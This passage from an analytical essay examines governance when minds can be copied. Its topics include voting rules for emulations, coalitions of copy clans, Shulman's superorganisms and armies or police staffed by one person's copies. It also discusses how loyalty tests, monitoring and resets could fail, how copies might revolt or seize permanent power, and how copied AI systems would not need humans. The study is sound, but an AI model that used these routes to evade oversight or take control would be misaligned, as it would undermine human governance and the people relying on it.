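Differences in speed also make it hard to decide how often to hold elections. A copy running at a thousand times human speed experiences four years in 35 hours. Elections that frequent would require biological residents to vote every day and a half, while elections every four calendar years would make the copy wait 4,000 subjective years between votes. Hanson thinks cities may separate into regions by speed, so each region could perhaps keep its own election calendar. But fast regions' laws on property or pollution would still affect people in slower regions, and those laws could change many times between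 two human elections.

### One original, one vote

In *3. Uploading*, part of a series of posts on ethics and AI, Roger Dearnaley proposes one vote for each biological original. Someone whose brain is destroyed in scanning passes their vote to their emulation. If the emulation copies itself, all the copies share that vote, under rules that they or the government must work out. If the original survives the scan, they share the vote with the copies. Dearnaley thinks this suits the human sense of fairness because each individual who was born still counts once.

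The rule removes any electoral reason to make copies, but it gives the workforce almost no voice. Suppose a thousand clans have a billion members each, at a thousand times human speed, and live alongside 8 billion biological humans. The three rules give very different results:

| Rule | Biological humans' share of the vote | What a clan gains from a million more copies at a thousandth of human speed |
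|---|---|---|
| One copy, one vote | 0.8% | 1 million votes |
| Votes in proportion to speed | 0.0008% | 1,000 votes |
| One original, one vote | More than 99.9999% | Nothing |

Under Dearnaley's rule, a trillion workers would share a thousand votes, or a billionth of a vote each. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel describes how such a rule could leave copies that want to go on living separate lives with too little representation. They could escape this only by merging with the others, which might be much like dying.

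Members could also gain control of a clan's vote by copying themselves. Suppose a clan has ten members with a tenth of a vote each, and one of them, Erin, makes ninety copies of herself. If the clan always divides its vote equally, Erin and her copies now control 91 per cent of it. A reader of *Ideas wanted* proposed requiring anyone who makes a copy to divide their own voting power with it. Erin and her copies would then share her original tenth, and the balance within the clan would change only when somebody changed their mind. But members of heavily copied branches, who do most of the work, would have the least say.

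Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, defend vote-sharing by asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans in the same situation. If humans could make any number of exact duplicates of themselves, they argue, we would expect constitutions to change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible change would require people to share their vote with their duplicates. If this is acceptable for humans, it should be acceptable for emulations too.

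The test is a good one, but it supports vote-sharing most strongly on the day of copying. After thirty years in different jobs and cities, two copies might agree no more often than identical twins, and nobody asks twins to share a vote. Shulman and Bostrom also imagine people who can have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. They expect governments would limit such births. But those limits would restrict the parents, and few people would reduce the children's votes once they had grown up. The example therefore supports limiting copying more than it supports giving existing copies smaller votes.

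Dearnaley's reasons for giving emulations rights are also in tension with his rule. He argues that emulations would be as upset as anyone else to be second-class citizens, and that people who planned to be scanned would campaign for emulations' rights beforehand. He could answer that a scanned person keeps the vote they had. That might satisfy members who think of the clan as one self, but it would not satisfy a copy who thinks of herself as a separate person and whose vote counts for a billionth of her neighbour's.

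### Rules that mix different ways of counting

James Hughes saw that counting clans and counting copies give opposite answers, and in his debate with Hanson he suggested that a legislature might use both. He compared this with the US Senate and House, with one chamber "based on personalities and the other on bodies". David Brin, a science-fiction writer who commented on the debate, liked the idea and thought there might be many such chambers.

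If copies have no physical bodies, "bodies" presumably means running copies. In a world of a thousand clans and 8 billion humans, humans would control the chamber of personalities and copies would control the chamber of bodies. If a law needed the approval of both, each side could block the other, so copies couldn't tax away human wealth and humans couldn't limit copies' working hours. Deadlock would keep existing laws in place, which would probably favour humans, since they would start out owning most of the capital. To stop clans from gaining votes by creating idle copies, the chamber of bodies might have to weight votes by how fast each copy runs.

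The two chambers would also work at different speeds. If human legislators took a month to consider a bill, copies running at a thousand times human speed would experience the wait as 83 years. Copies would be under great pressure to let officials act without waiting, and an emergency power that lasted one week for humans would last 19 years for the copies.

Another approach is to discount votes by the similarity between voters, so that near-duplicates count for little and copies regain their influence as they diverge. Suppose officials could score the similarity between two people from 0 for strangers to 1 for exact duplicates. They could divide each person's vote by the sum of that person's similarities to everybody, including themselves. If any two members of a clan of *n* copies have a similarity of *r*, the clan as a whole gets:

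*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) votes

A million exact duplicates get one vote between them. A million copies with a similarity of 0.5 get almost two, and a million with a similarity of 0.01 get about 100. A clan whose members have a similarity of *r* can't get more than 1 ÷ *r* votes, however many copies it makes.

The rule needs no family records, and it treats a copy made thirty years ago differently from one made this morning. But a clan could cheat by giving each copy a different favourite colour, accent and set of hobbies, or by varying other traits that don't matter to it. The copies might then score as strangers while still agreeing on every political question. If officials measured political opinions instead, people would lose votes for agreeing with each other, which would penalise any popular idea. Measuring whole brains would require the same access to private minds as speed-weighted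 voting.

Hanson expects copies to try random juries of voters. A city would draw a small group by lot to study a question and decide it. Each juror would have good reason to study the question, because one vote matters much more among 101 people than among a million. Drawing lots also weakens a bare majority. The clan with 1,000,001 copies in the city of a million would win every ordinary election but control only about half of all juries of 101. If the clan made two million copies, however, it would have two-thirds of the pool and a majority on almost every jury. The city would still have to decide who is eligible for the draw.

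Decision markets, in which speculators bet on what will happen if the government takes a particular decision, don't require counting people. If a city wants to know whether to build a cooling plant, it can open two markets in an asset that pays out according to the city's total income next year. Trades in the first market are cancelled if the city doesn't build the plant, and trades in the second are cancelled if it does. If the asset's price is higher in the first market, speculators expect the plant to raise income, and the city builds it. A million copies with a dollar each have no more influence on the price than one trader with a million dollars.

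Somebody must still choose the market's goal, as a reader of Armstrong's post pointed out, and this brings back the question of who counts. Suppose a city has a million residents who earn $50,000 each, and a new policy would add 10 million copies who earn $10,000 each. The city's total income would triple, while its average income would fall to about $13,600. The market would therefore favour the policy if the goal were to raise total income, but reject it if the goal were to raise average income. Hanson expects that competing clans and cities may choose profit or long-term influence as the goal. A retired human who produces nothing would matter to such a city only as an investor, a customer or a cost.

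Hughes objected that Hanson's work was moving away from democratic deliberation and towards markets. In their debate, Hanson denied that he opposed deliberation and said he admired James Fishkin's experiments, in which ordinary citizens study and discuss an issue before giving their opinions. Hughes admired them too, and thought deliberation and markets would complement each other. A city could let a random group deliberate about its goals and let markets judge which policies would achieve them. That would be a sensible way to divide the work, but the city would again need to agree on who could be in the group.

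### Coalitions of clans

If copies vote in large numbers, Hanson predicts that shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of cities and firms, leading to heavy lobbying and constant changes of policy. He guesses that even the largest clan would have only about a third of all copies, so every clan would need allies.

Such alliances could be very unstable. Suppose three clans of equal size share a city and must divide a budget of $90 million by majority vote. Clans A and B agree to take $45 million each and leave C with nothing. C then offers B $50 million and keeps $40 million, so B changes sides. A then offers C $45 million, which C accepts because it is more than $40 million. B now has nothing and wants a new deal. Whatever the division, two of the clans would prefer a different one and can vote for it.

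Today's voters face the same problem in principle, but persuading millions of separate people to change parties takes years. A clan of copies might change sides after one meeting. Each change could cancel contracts, move subsidies and make half-finished buildings useless. At a thousand times human speed, ten years of such changes would take less than four days.

Clans would also have an advantage over separate individuals because their members can share the work of becoming informed. One member could spend a thousand hours studying a question, at a cost of about $1,000, and advise a billion others who trust her as they trust themselves. An ordinary voter has little reason to spend even one hour on it. Hanson expects clans to discourage internal arguments, so most members would probably follow the advice.

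If a clan has a third of the votes and only 90 per cent of its members vote as it recommends, a candidate it opposes still needs 70 per cent of everyone else's votes to win. In a city that specialises in one trade, the leading clan might even have a majority, and it would if clan sizes followed the pattern of Hanson's brands. It could then win every election for as long as the trade lasted, and the city would lose one of the main benefits on Armstrong's list, the removal of groups that stay in power too long.

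Hanson says copies may try many policies to limit coalition politics. Requiring the city to spend the same amount on every resident would make the budget game much less profitable. The city could also require more than two-thirds of the votes for any change, so that all three clans would have to agree. This would stop the cycling, but it would let each clan block any reform. Copies who hate disruption might accept that, and so might biological humans if the laws already protected their property.

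### Whether copies should vote at all

The main argument against giving copies the vote is that humans would lose control of government without anybody breaking the law. Shulman and Bostrom write that if digital minds became a huge majority, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over welfare payments and the system of property rights. A million copies whose number doubled every month would outnumber 8 billion humans after thirteen months. Taking back their votes would then need the consent of an electorate made up mostly of copies.

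This argument doesn't require any copy to matter more than a human. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, criticized the original paper for failing to separate two claims: that a single digital mind might benefit from resources more than any human could, and that digital minds might be numerous. Only the second matters for elections, so someone who rejects all claims about superhuman welfare still has to decide how to represent a trillion ordinary people.

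Humans could try to reserve the vote for themselves. Shulman and Bostrom note that states already favour their own citizens over foreigners who are poorer and just as deserving, but they ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. Very alien minds might deserve different treatment because they have different needs, but Shulman and Bostrom say this doesn't justify treating emulations differently, because their minds are so similar to ours. Humans also can't easily claim that emulations are outsiders, since a copy who manages the hospital is more a part of the community than a stranger on another continent.

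Excluding copies would also have strange results for individuals. A woman could vote on Monday, go through a destructive scan on Tuesday, and on Wednesday have the same memories and opinions but no vote. Bostrom and Shulman propose two principles against this kind of discrimination. If two beings function the same way and have the same conscious experience, neither the material they run on nor how they came into existence should affect their moral status.

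However, Bostrom and Shulman think that beings with equal moral status may still have different legal rights for practical reasons. For example, they say governments might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, to remove the incentive to make them. That is reasonable if the copies come from someone who copied themselves to sway an election, since each copy remembers planning it. It is much harder to justify for victims of mind theft, who would lose political power because somebody else had committed a crime against them.

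A commenter under *Ideas wanted* suggested that anyone who makes an illegal copy should have their property and rights transferred to the copy. This would deter most people and compensate stolen copies. But another reader pointed out that if someone made a hundred illegal copies, each would get only a hundredth of a vote and a hundredth of the property.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, raises the possibility that some digital minds will have no interest in taking part in politics. Emulations would inherit their originals' interest in politics, but employers might prefer to copy people who would rather work than campaign. Treating these copies' silence as consent would be risky. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass", so every member's agreement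 would be little evidence that the arrangement is fair.

Dearnaley also argues for rights on safety grounds. Replying to comments under *3. Uploading*, he wrote that sabotage becomes more effective as technology grows more complex, so an advanced society can't risk having even a small group of skilled and angry people. A commenter answered that troublemakers could be powered down or copied less often, and noted that in many past societies most people had little or no power.

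Those societies show that a majority can remain disenfranchised for centuries, but their rulers didn't depend on that majority for nearly all skilled work, as biological humans would depend on copies. Powering down a rebel is simple, but becomes much harder if the rebel's clan runs the computer centre. The stability on Armstrong's list comes from letting powerful groups win power peacefully, and limiting the vote to humans, or to one original at a time, would exclude the group with the most practical power.

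In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill consider a more limited set of rights for digital people, such as rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. They also suggest a right to leave certain conditions permanently, so that nobody could reload a saved copy that had objected to being reloaded. These rights could prevent great harm without giving copies control of the government. But they acknowledge that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Property rights alone might have that effect once copies were rich. And if copies can't vote, human voters could repeal the protections whenever they became expensive.

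Humans and copies might instead govern themselves separately. On the mailing list where Hanson and Hughes debated, Russell Wallace proposed regions that may not interfere with one another. As Hughes understood the proposal, a very powerful and benevolent AI would enforce the borders between a region for uploads and one for biological humans. Hughes objected that outsiders sometimes have good reason to intervene, such as when a region abuses its people. He also thought that an enforcer strong enough to keep the peace would be a monarch unless people could remove it. If they could, it would be part of a global democracy. The regions would then need a common voting rule.

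*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's whole approach as too conservative, because it tries to adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which the Declaration's basic categories won't survive. For emulations, this is partly right. They would have human needs and fears, so rights against torture or theft would still make sense. But copying would undermine the idea of a person as a single, countable individual, and voting depends on that idea more than any other right does.

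Copies and humans have room for a bargain, because a rich society of copies would need to spend very little to protect humans. Shulman and Bostrom think that giving humans 0.01 per cent of resources and digital minds the rest could be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because the total would be so much larger. A constitution could let copies govern themselves and give humans a permanent veto over changes to human property and safety. Copies would have to keep respecting that veto after humans could no longer enforce it, and whether they did would depend heavily on whose copies served in the police and the army.

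## One person's copies as an army, a police force or a government

A ruler today depends on many people who can refuse orders. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, and clerks can deliberately lose the files of people marked for arrest. If copies of one person held all those jobs, a ruler might never face a refusal. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that groups of copies suited to such work would form for ordinary economic reasons and then spread. He called these groups superorganisms, and their members would accept deletion for the group's sake.

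### From deleted copies to superorganisms

People do their best work for only part of the day, so Shulman suggests that an employer start every short task from a state saved when the copy was at its best. The employer would then delete the copy when the task is done, much as the owner ends each copy before it grows resentful. If a task needs long preparation, one copy learns the material and the employer saves a new state to use for the short tasks that follow. Shulman thinks this could raise output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. The method works only with copies that accept deletion.

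Training offers a larger gain because improvements can accumulate. Teachers could try a different method on each of a thousand copies, keep the copy that did best, make the next thousand from it and delete the rest. Suppose the methods' effects on output follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The best of a thousand would then add about 6.5 per cent, and ten rounds would add about 87 per cent. A clan that refused to delete anybody would have to support 999 less productive members after every round. Shulman expects similar experiments with software changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so these experiments depend even more on deletion.

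Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would let them agree to this. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and someone who agrees with him may regard deletion, followed by a restart from last night's backup, as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might think deletion is death and accept it anyway, as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for her country.

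Trust in the copies is based on testing the saved state they are made from. Every copy starts with the same motives, so testers can examine some copies, tempt them in staged situations and monitor their software directly to learn what motives the others will start with. Because experience might later change those motives, members agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the tested state.

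Such tests would be better than any an army can run on recruits, but they could not rule out disloyalty. If a million copies face a staged bribe and none takes it, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a million would. An army of a billion might still contain 3,000 who would. The result also applies only to similar bribes. An untested temptation could corrupt the whole army at once, because all the soldiers started out alike.

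Competition then spreads these groups, as it spreads the clan of a slightly better lawyer. A superorganism could also profit from a costly improvement without help from the courts, because its members would not make too many copies of themselves. One government might ban superorganisms, but its economy would fall behind. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and the one that allows superorganisms doubles its output every four weeks while the one that bans them takes five. After a year, the first country's output will be about six times as large as the second's.

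### The war that costs 90 per cent

Shulman gives the example of two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. Citizens who care about their own survival would have a strong reason not to attack, since each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. If they form a superorganism, Shulman writes, the loss would be "no worse than the normal deletion and replacement of everyday affairs". The survivors would build new hardware from the spoils and copy themselves until they had restored the population. An economy that doubled every month would need a little over three months to recover from a 90 per cent loss.

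The example removes only one motive for peace, the fear of death. Hanson notes that copies needn't fear death but would still fear the destruction of war, and a power that has completely destroyed its rival may find few spoils. A third power would also weaken the case for attacking. If three equal powers share the world and one attacks another on these terms, the attacker ends up a tenth the size of the power that stayed out. Its rapid recovery would not close the gap, since the third power would be growing just as fast.

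Self-concerned copies might also be less cautious than Shulman assumes. If they keep backups in safe places and regard a restart as survival, a citizen who loses her hardware would lose some memories and perhaps wait a few months to be restarted. Such copies would make the world more dangerous than one of biological humans, but they would also narrow the difference between a superorganism and any other society of copies.

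### Staffing a state and policing a treaty

A government that trusted one saved state of an emulated person could copy it billions of times to staff its army, civil service and police. Each copy would work for a short period before a fresh one replaced it, so no officer would serve long enough to change sides. Shulman suggests there could be one copy for each of the other residents.

One watcher per resident would take up half of all the hardware that runs minds, because a watcher that runs as fast as the person it watches needs as much hardware. One watcher for every hundred residents would take about 1 per cent. East Germany's secret police had roughly one full-time employee for every 180 people, and those employees needed sleep, had relatives and could be bribed.

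Shulman stresses that the same force could stop people building weapons of mass destruction, enforce limits on copying or uphold a liberal constitution, or it could create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Some uses might even protect privacy, if the police forget what they have searched.

Hanson describes a device he calls a safe, for a ruler who wants support for a decision based on secret evidence. The ruler and a doubtful citizen each put a spur into a sealed system. The ruler's spur shows the evidence to the citizen's spur, which answers yes or no. Only that answer leaves the safe, and both spurs end. The citizen learns whether she would agree if she saw the evidence, but not what the evidence is. The safe must run on hardware she trusts, because a ruler who controlled the machine could fake the answer or keep restarting her spur until it agreed.

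The same idea could help states that distrust each other. Treaties on dangerous weapons need inspectors, but inspectors can spy. Suppose copies of one person run country A and copies of another run country B. Shulman proposes joint teams of inspectors drawn from both. They live inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and they all see the same sensor feeds. Each member has an independent way to warn the outside world of a violation. Messages must be public, and short enough that nobody can hide a code in them. The program regularly returns the inspectors to their saved states, so they forget what they saw. If the team sends one yes-or-no report a day, a year of inspection can reveal at most 365 yes-or-no facts.

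Someone still has to build and house the computer that runs the program. Each state would want to check the chips, because a hidden fault in them would defeat the scheme. But checking one machine is easier than searching a country. Shulman thinks governments could scale up such teams until many superorganisms had joined in a single world order.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Shulman's paper in October 2011 in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. *Superintelligence 17*, a post for the reading group on Bostrom's book, calls him perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that the future will have many powers rather than one. He distinguished Shulman's claim that evolution generally leads to superorganisms, because shared values are easy to achieve and help a lot, from his claim that emulation makes them especially easy.

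Hanson argues against the general claim by noting that larger groups tend to share values less. The parts of one brain share values closely, a family less closely, and a species hardly at all. Likewise, a team or a firm is more united than a nation. If shared values were easy to achieve at any scale, he would expect evolution and history to have produced more of them at the largest scales. He also doubts that a large mind stores its values separately, like a small file that could be installed in every part. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting those changes could take a lot of work.

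Hanson objects to the emulation argument because he thinks copies of one template would make a poor workforce. Copies assigned to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average across jobs may be much worse at each job than the best copy for that job. There would also be less innovation. Hanson also thinks testing and selecting for loyalty would have drawbacks. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so pushing minds further in that direction would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

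He also thinks copies could get most of the gains through property, contracts and trade. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough, and they didn't need to love the farmers who replaced them. A copy could agree before it exists that it will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to run. This would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but they wouldn't need to be devoted to a group. Copies would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft and enslavement by other clans, and applying the same rights within a clan would add little cost.

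Hanson says that even if sharing values more closely were an advantage, it would only make the groups that share them somewhat larger than they are now. In a note added to the post, he grants that all the workers in some range of jobs may be copies of one intensely trained person, which would help them cooperate a little better. He sees no reason this should extend to a world power.

Shulman wrote in reply to a reader of the exchange that he thought emulation probably wouldn't come first. He had explored what would follow if it did, and thought some of the reasoning applied without emulation. His reply does not affect Hanson's points about cost.

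Some of those points are weaker than they look. A clan could have diverse skills without using many different originals. It could train a thousand specialists from one original, test each for loyalty, and copy all thousand. If each specialist had a million copies, the extra testing would add little work per copy. Shulman's scheme already allows new saved states after a copy has learned a job. Similarly, the trillions of cells in a human body share a genome, do very different jobs, and mostly cooperate, because only a few of them can pass anything on to the next generation. Cancer shows that this cooperation can fail, but it works on a far larger scale than any family.

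The argument from contracts applies better to lawyers than to soldiers. A court can make a lawyer keep her bargain because the police enforce its rulings, but no further force exists to make the police keep theirs. If a general commands the only army and has agreed to stop running on Friday, she will stop only if she or her troops want her to. Copies' values therefore matter most in the army, the police and the government, even if Hanson is right about the rest of the economy.

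How large an organisation of copies could grow also depends on why large organisations fail today. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a post about AI systems loyal to a single person, argues that companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. It traces much of that cost to differences in values, as when managers hide bad news or employees must prove their worth. Copies loyal to one person would avoid most of this, so the post finds no efficiency reason why one agent's copies shouldn't run a whole economy. But copies with identical goals can still know different things, and signal delays make this worse. A ruler running at a million times human speed would experience a wait of about nine hours for a message from 10,000 kilometres away. The ruler would have to leave many decisions to local copies, whose experience would then differ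 from the ruler's.

### Whether copies of one person would stay loyal

Identical twins, who share nearly all their genes and usually grow up together, are the closest existing test of how loyal copies would be to each other. Theories of kin altruism hold that people care about relatives in proportion to the genes they share. Thomas Noe, who studies family firms, writes that a parent and child, or two siblings, count only about half of an action's effect on each other. The theory implies that identical twins should count all of it, but few do. They marry different people, keep separate bank accounts and sometimes fall out, and their scores on personality tests correlate at only about 0.5.

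Twins are an imperfect guide to how copies would treat each other. Unlike twins, copies have everything in common up to the moment of copying, including memories and plans. But twins grow up together, whereas two copies of an adult may never have met anyone like themselves and have no habit of sharing.

Copies with the same values may still be disloyal to each other. Two copies of a selfish man each want to prosper himself, and after copying they are different people. A reader of Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias argued that a superorganism needs particular values, not merely shared ones. If every member believes the individual is paramount, or if they are all psychopaths, their agreement helps nobody. A superorganism works when each member values the group's needs, as its chain of command states them, above its own life.

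Noe's account of kinship suggests that the founder of a clan might try to instil such values because ancestors care more about their descendants than the descendants care about each other. Shulman makes the same point about copying. If Anna makes two copies, Beth and Carol, and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other as much as she cares about them, even if they otherwise wouldn't. She could use the training experiments to instil this concern.

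Moderate concern for the clan would protect it well against outsiders. If a copy could sell a secret for $1 million and the sale would cost the rest of the clan $100 million, she would refuse as long as she gave the clan's money more than a hundredth of the weight she gave her own. In theory, siblings already give each other's money more weight than that.

Rivalry inside the clan is harder to prevent. If one copy of Anna overthrows another, the clan loses almost nothing, because the new ruler has the same aims and abilities as the old one. A copy can therefore be devoted to the clan and still see no reason why the other Anna should be in charge. A guard also has a great deal to gain from taking over if she is ended after an hour's duty while the ruler runs fast and lives for centuries. People who seize power tend to be ambitious and unwilling to take orders, so a dictator who staffs the palace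 guard with his own copies gets guards who share those traits and remember expecting to rule.

He could find out whether his copies will accept the change by saving his state, starting a copy, telling it that it is a guard and seeing what it does. If it rebels, he needs to copy somebody humbler, and then he depends on another person's loyalty. Hanson thinks the economy would solve a gentler version of this problem by selecting for personalities that are good at governing copies of themselves.

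Resets protect against disloyalty better in the lower ranks than in the higher ones, where a traitor could do more harm. Suppose a copy has a 1 per cent chance of turning disloyal in each year it experiences. Among guards who are reset after an hour, about one in 900,000 would have turned by the end of a shift. But generals need to remember the campaign and governors need to know their provinces, so they could not be reset as often. Of a thousand officials who serve for ten years without a reset, about 96 would turn.

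Bostrom suggests in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that an emulated person who is about to alter their own mind could appoint an unaltered copy as overseer, with authority to reverse the changes if it disapproves. A ruler could similarly have old saved states judge long-serving officials. But the judge would know nothing of the years since it was saved, so it might mistake an official's sensible change of mind for treason.

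### Obedience when every soldier thinks alike

Rulers also depend on what their followers expect of one another. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) explains this with the folk theorem of repeated games, which shows that people who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain almost any rule of conduct, provided they treat whoever breaks it worse afterwards. Likewise, a leader has authority because the community recognises the leader, and each follower obeys partly because the others do. An unpopular dictator may survive for years because discontented officers don't know which colleagues would join them.

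If soldiers are fresh copies of the same saved state, one who concludes that the ruler must go can infer that every other soldier with the same information has concluded it too. An army of copies might therefore obey perfectly until it revolts as a whole. A careful ruler would give each unit different information and reset the soldiers often. At a thousand times human speed, a shift that feels like an hour to the copies lasts 3.6 seconds. Conspirators who forget everything at the end of a shift would have to plan and finish their coup in that time, or leave notes for successors who might report them.

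An army of copies reset to one saved state would free a ruler from needing the consent of millions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI, made a similar point about copied AI systems, telling the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that whoever controls them "does not need humans". But the ruler would still depend on whoever keeps the saved state. If a technician replaced that file with another person's, the entire army would change sides at its next reset. Several keepers with separate keys would make this harder, though the ruler would have to trust them not to act together.

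### Faster rulers and favoured relatives

Hanson rejects the idea of a world-sized superorganism but expects strong central rulers to be more feasible than they are now. Leaders can run faster than the people they govern, put their own spurs in posts that require trust, and use safes to reassure wary citizens.

A king with a thousand officials can't watch them all, so he relies on inspectors who have interests of their own. An emulated king could send a spur, a short-lived copy of himself, to question each official for an hour. Reading a one-minute report from each spur would take him nearly 17 hours, but if he ran at ten times his officials' speed, they would wait only about an hour and forty minutes. He would not remember the interviews, because nobody knows how to merge the spurs' memories into his. Rich opponents could also buy speed and make spurs, so a ruler would keep this advantage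 only by outspending them or controlling the hardware.

Loyalty to a clan can also weaken a state. Hanson expects copies to trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins, which would make nepotism a bigger problem than it is today. A judge might have to try a member of her own clan, or a safety inspector might have to close a factory that his clan owns. Hanson thinks such conflicts of interest could undermine trust in professional experts enough that copies would rely on them less. Colleagues in a clan that discourages internal arguments might also keep quiet about a cover-up.

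In *Beware Extended Family*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that the first places where human clans were weak, such as northern Europe, developed bigger and stronger firms, cities and nations, and are richer today. People with strong family cultures are happier and healthier, other things being equal, but more nepotistic in firms and politics. He concludes that strong clans tend to help their members but harm trust, fairness and the rule of law. The societies he compares differ in many other ways, and their clans consist of cousins, who share far less with each other than copies do.

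Econlib's *Kling on Clans* (2013) quotes a summary of Mark Weiner's book *The Rule of the Clan*, which holds that clans inevitably rule where there is no strong state. Clans can keep order, but feuds break the peace, trade with strangers suffers because nobody can rely on contracts, and individuals give up their autonomy to the group. If the same pattern holds for copies, an economy of large copy clans would need a strong state to restrain them.

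A state staffed by one clan would do little to restrain that clan. One alternative, based on Shulman's joint inspection teams, is for every domestic police patrol to include copies from several rival clans. If copies from each clan would cover up a given crime 5 per cent of the time, and they decided independently, a patrol from three clans would do so about once in 8,000 cases. The clans could still agree on which of each other's offences to ignore.

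### Rule that nobody can reverse

Tyrannies usually end because the ruler dies, the guards desert, foreign rivals win a war or show people a better life, or a generation grows up that no longer believes in the regime. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors soon emptied most of the camps, and China began its market reforms within a few years of Mao's death in 1976. An emulated ruler could restart from a backup and never need a successor, and resets could keep emulated guards and officials from changing. Shulman, citing Caplan's 2008 chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*, counts permanent totalitarianism as an existential risk, Bostrom's term for any outcome that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

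A ruler whose subjects lived in virtual surroundings could go further. Whoever controls the computers that run a society could program them to restore the whole population to an earlier state whenever a chosen feature changed, such as who is in power or which religion most people follow. The citizens could not vote this rule away, and after each reset they would not remember having tried. Only someone outside with access to the computers could end it. A population could use the same method to stop any dictator from taking power or to protect certain rights permanently.

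Foreign competition would still threaten such a regime unless it ruled everywhere. A regime that did would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton needn't be a dictatorship, and Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers and even a widely shared moral code that enforces itself.

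Bostrom sees a strong reason to want a singleton, a power with no outside rivals. He imagines one world in which uploads outsource more and more of their mental functions to specialists until no conscious person remains, and another in which everyone survives by "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". If such lives are the most competitive, a country that protects leisure and humour will lose ground to countries that don't, and may give up its policy before it is overrun. Only a singleton could keep taxing or banning the most ruthless competitors forever. Shulman adds that competing superorganisms would feel pressure to adopt profitable changes to their minds even when these risked insanity or a change of values. He therefore expects copies to try to form a singleton before they spread into space, because distance would make one infeasible afterwards.

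Bostrom acknowledges that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent, and he treats whether to promote a singleton now as a separate question. Setting up a world body to break up any group that grows too large doesn't easily avoid the choice. When a reader raised the idea, Shulman replied that a commission able to overcome every local challenge would itself be a singleton.

Permanent rule may be harder to achieve than these arguments suggest. A ruler who restarts from a century-old backup must rely on advisers to learn what has changed, and they can mislead him. If Hanson is right about ageing minds, a ruler who doesn't restart grows inflexible. A regime that resets its officials also erases much of what they learn about its mistakes, and if they all come from one saved state, every ministry shares its flaws. These weaknesses would be fatal if a rival were ready to exploit them,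 but without rivals even a badly run regime might last a very long time. Its character would depend largely on who its first copies were, which is why Shulman advises choosing the earliest emulations with care.

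## Choosing the first people copied, and limiting the number of copies

If the first people copied could end up staffing a state, there is a case for choosing them deliberately instead of leaving the choice to employers and lenders. Governments could also limit how many copies anyone makes. Choosing the first people is much easier than limiting copies, but without limits the market might soon undo the choice.

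### Whom to scan first

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare choosing the first person to emulate to "deciding what sort of god we would like to have". They think emulation will inevitably lead to superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's. They expect the first emulation to have a perfect memory and to do in a fraction of a second what takes a person hours. Since the emulation would start with the original's personality and values, they want a rigorous process for choosing that person.

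The premise goes further than the paper's assumptions allow. The paper also assumes that an emulation would be indistinguishable from the original brain, so it would forget whatever the original would forget. But a person of ordinary abilities could still become extremely powerful by running as many fast copies, so the choice of whom to copy would matter even if no copy became superintelligent.

Feygin and colleagues look for guidance in earlier cases of choosing people for new or powerful roles. The United States requires little of a president beyond age, citizenship and residency. They think such minimal requirements may work where other institutions check the winner's power, but they would not choose the first upload by popular vote. They prefer the qualities expected of Supreme Court justices, such as competence, impartiality, empathy and wisdom. They also favour expert volunteers who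 go through long training, as in the early astronaut programmes. The Human Genome Project barred its laboratories' staff from donating DNA, partly because they might feel pressured to volunteer, and Feygin and colleagues would likewise exclude everyone who works on the emulation project and their relatives.

Candidates would have to be volunteers who understand the risks. They would be at least 21, the highest age of majority in the world, and at most 65, the age limit for pilots. The paper rules out people with serious brain injuries, certain mental disorders or convictions for violent crime. It describes the ideal candidate using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values. This person would care a lot about universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) and benevolence (the welfare of people one deals with), and little about power. The paper also favors candidates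 who value achievement and self-direction, because people with those values tend to be happier.

Few people would fit this description. In Schwartz's theory, achievement is next to power and opposite benevolence, so people who care most about achievement tend to care less about others' welfare. The paper also calls for somebody passive who avoids conflict, which is hard to combine with a strong wish for self-direction.

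The project would select people in three stages. It would first advertise as widely as it could and collect short essays and medical details. It would then give the remaining applicants personality tests, made "a bit long and tedious" to discourage the half-hearted. Finally, a small group would live with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, so that the researchers could observe the candidates' behavior and the candidates would have time to withdraw.

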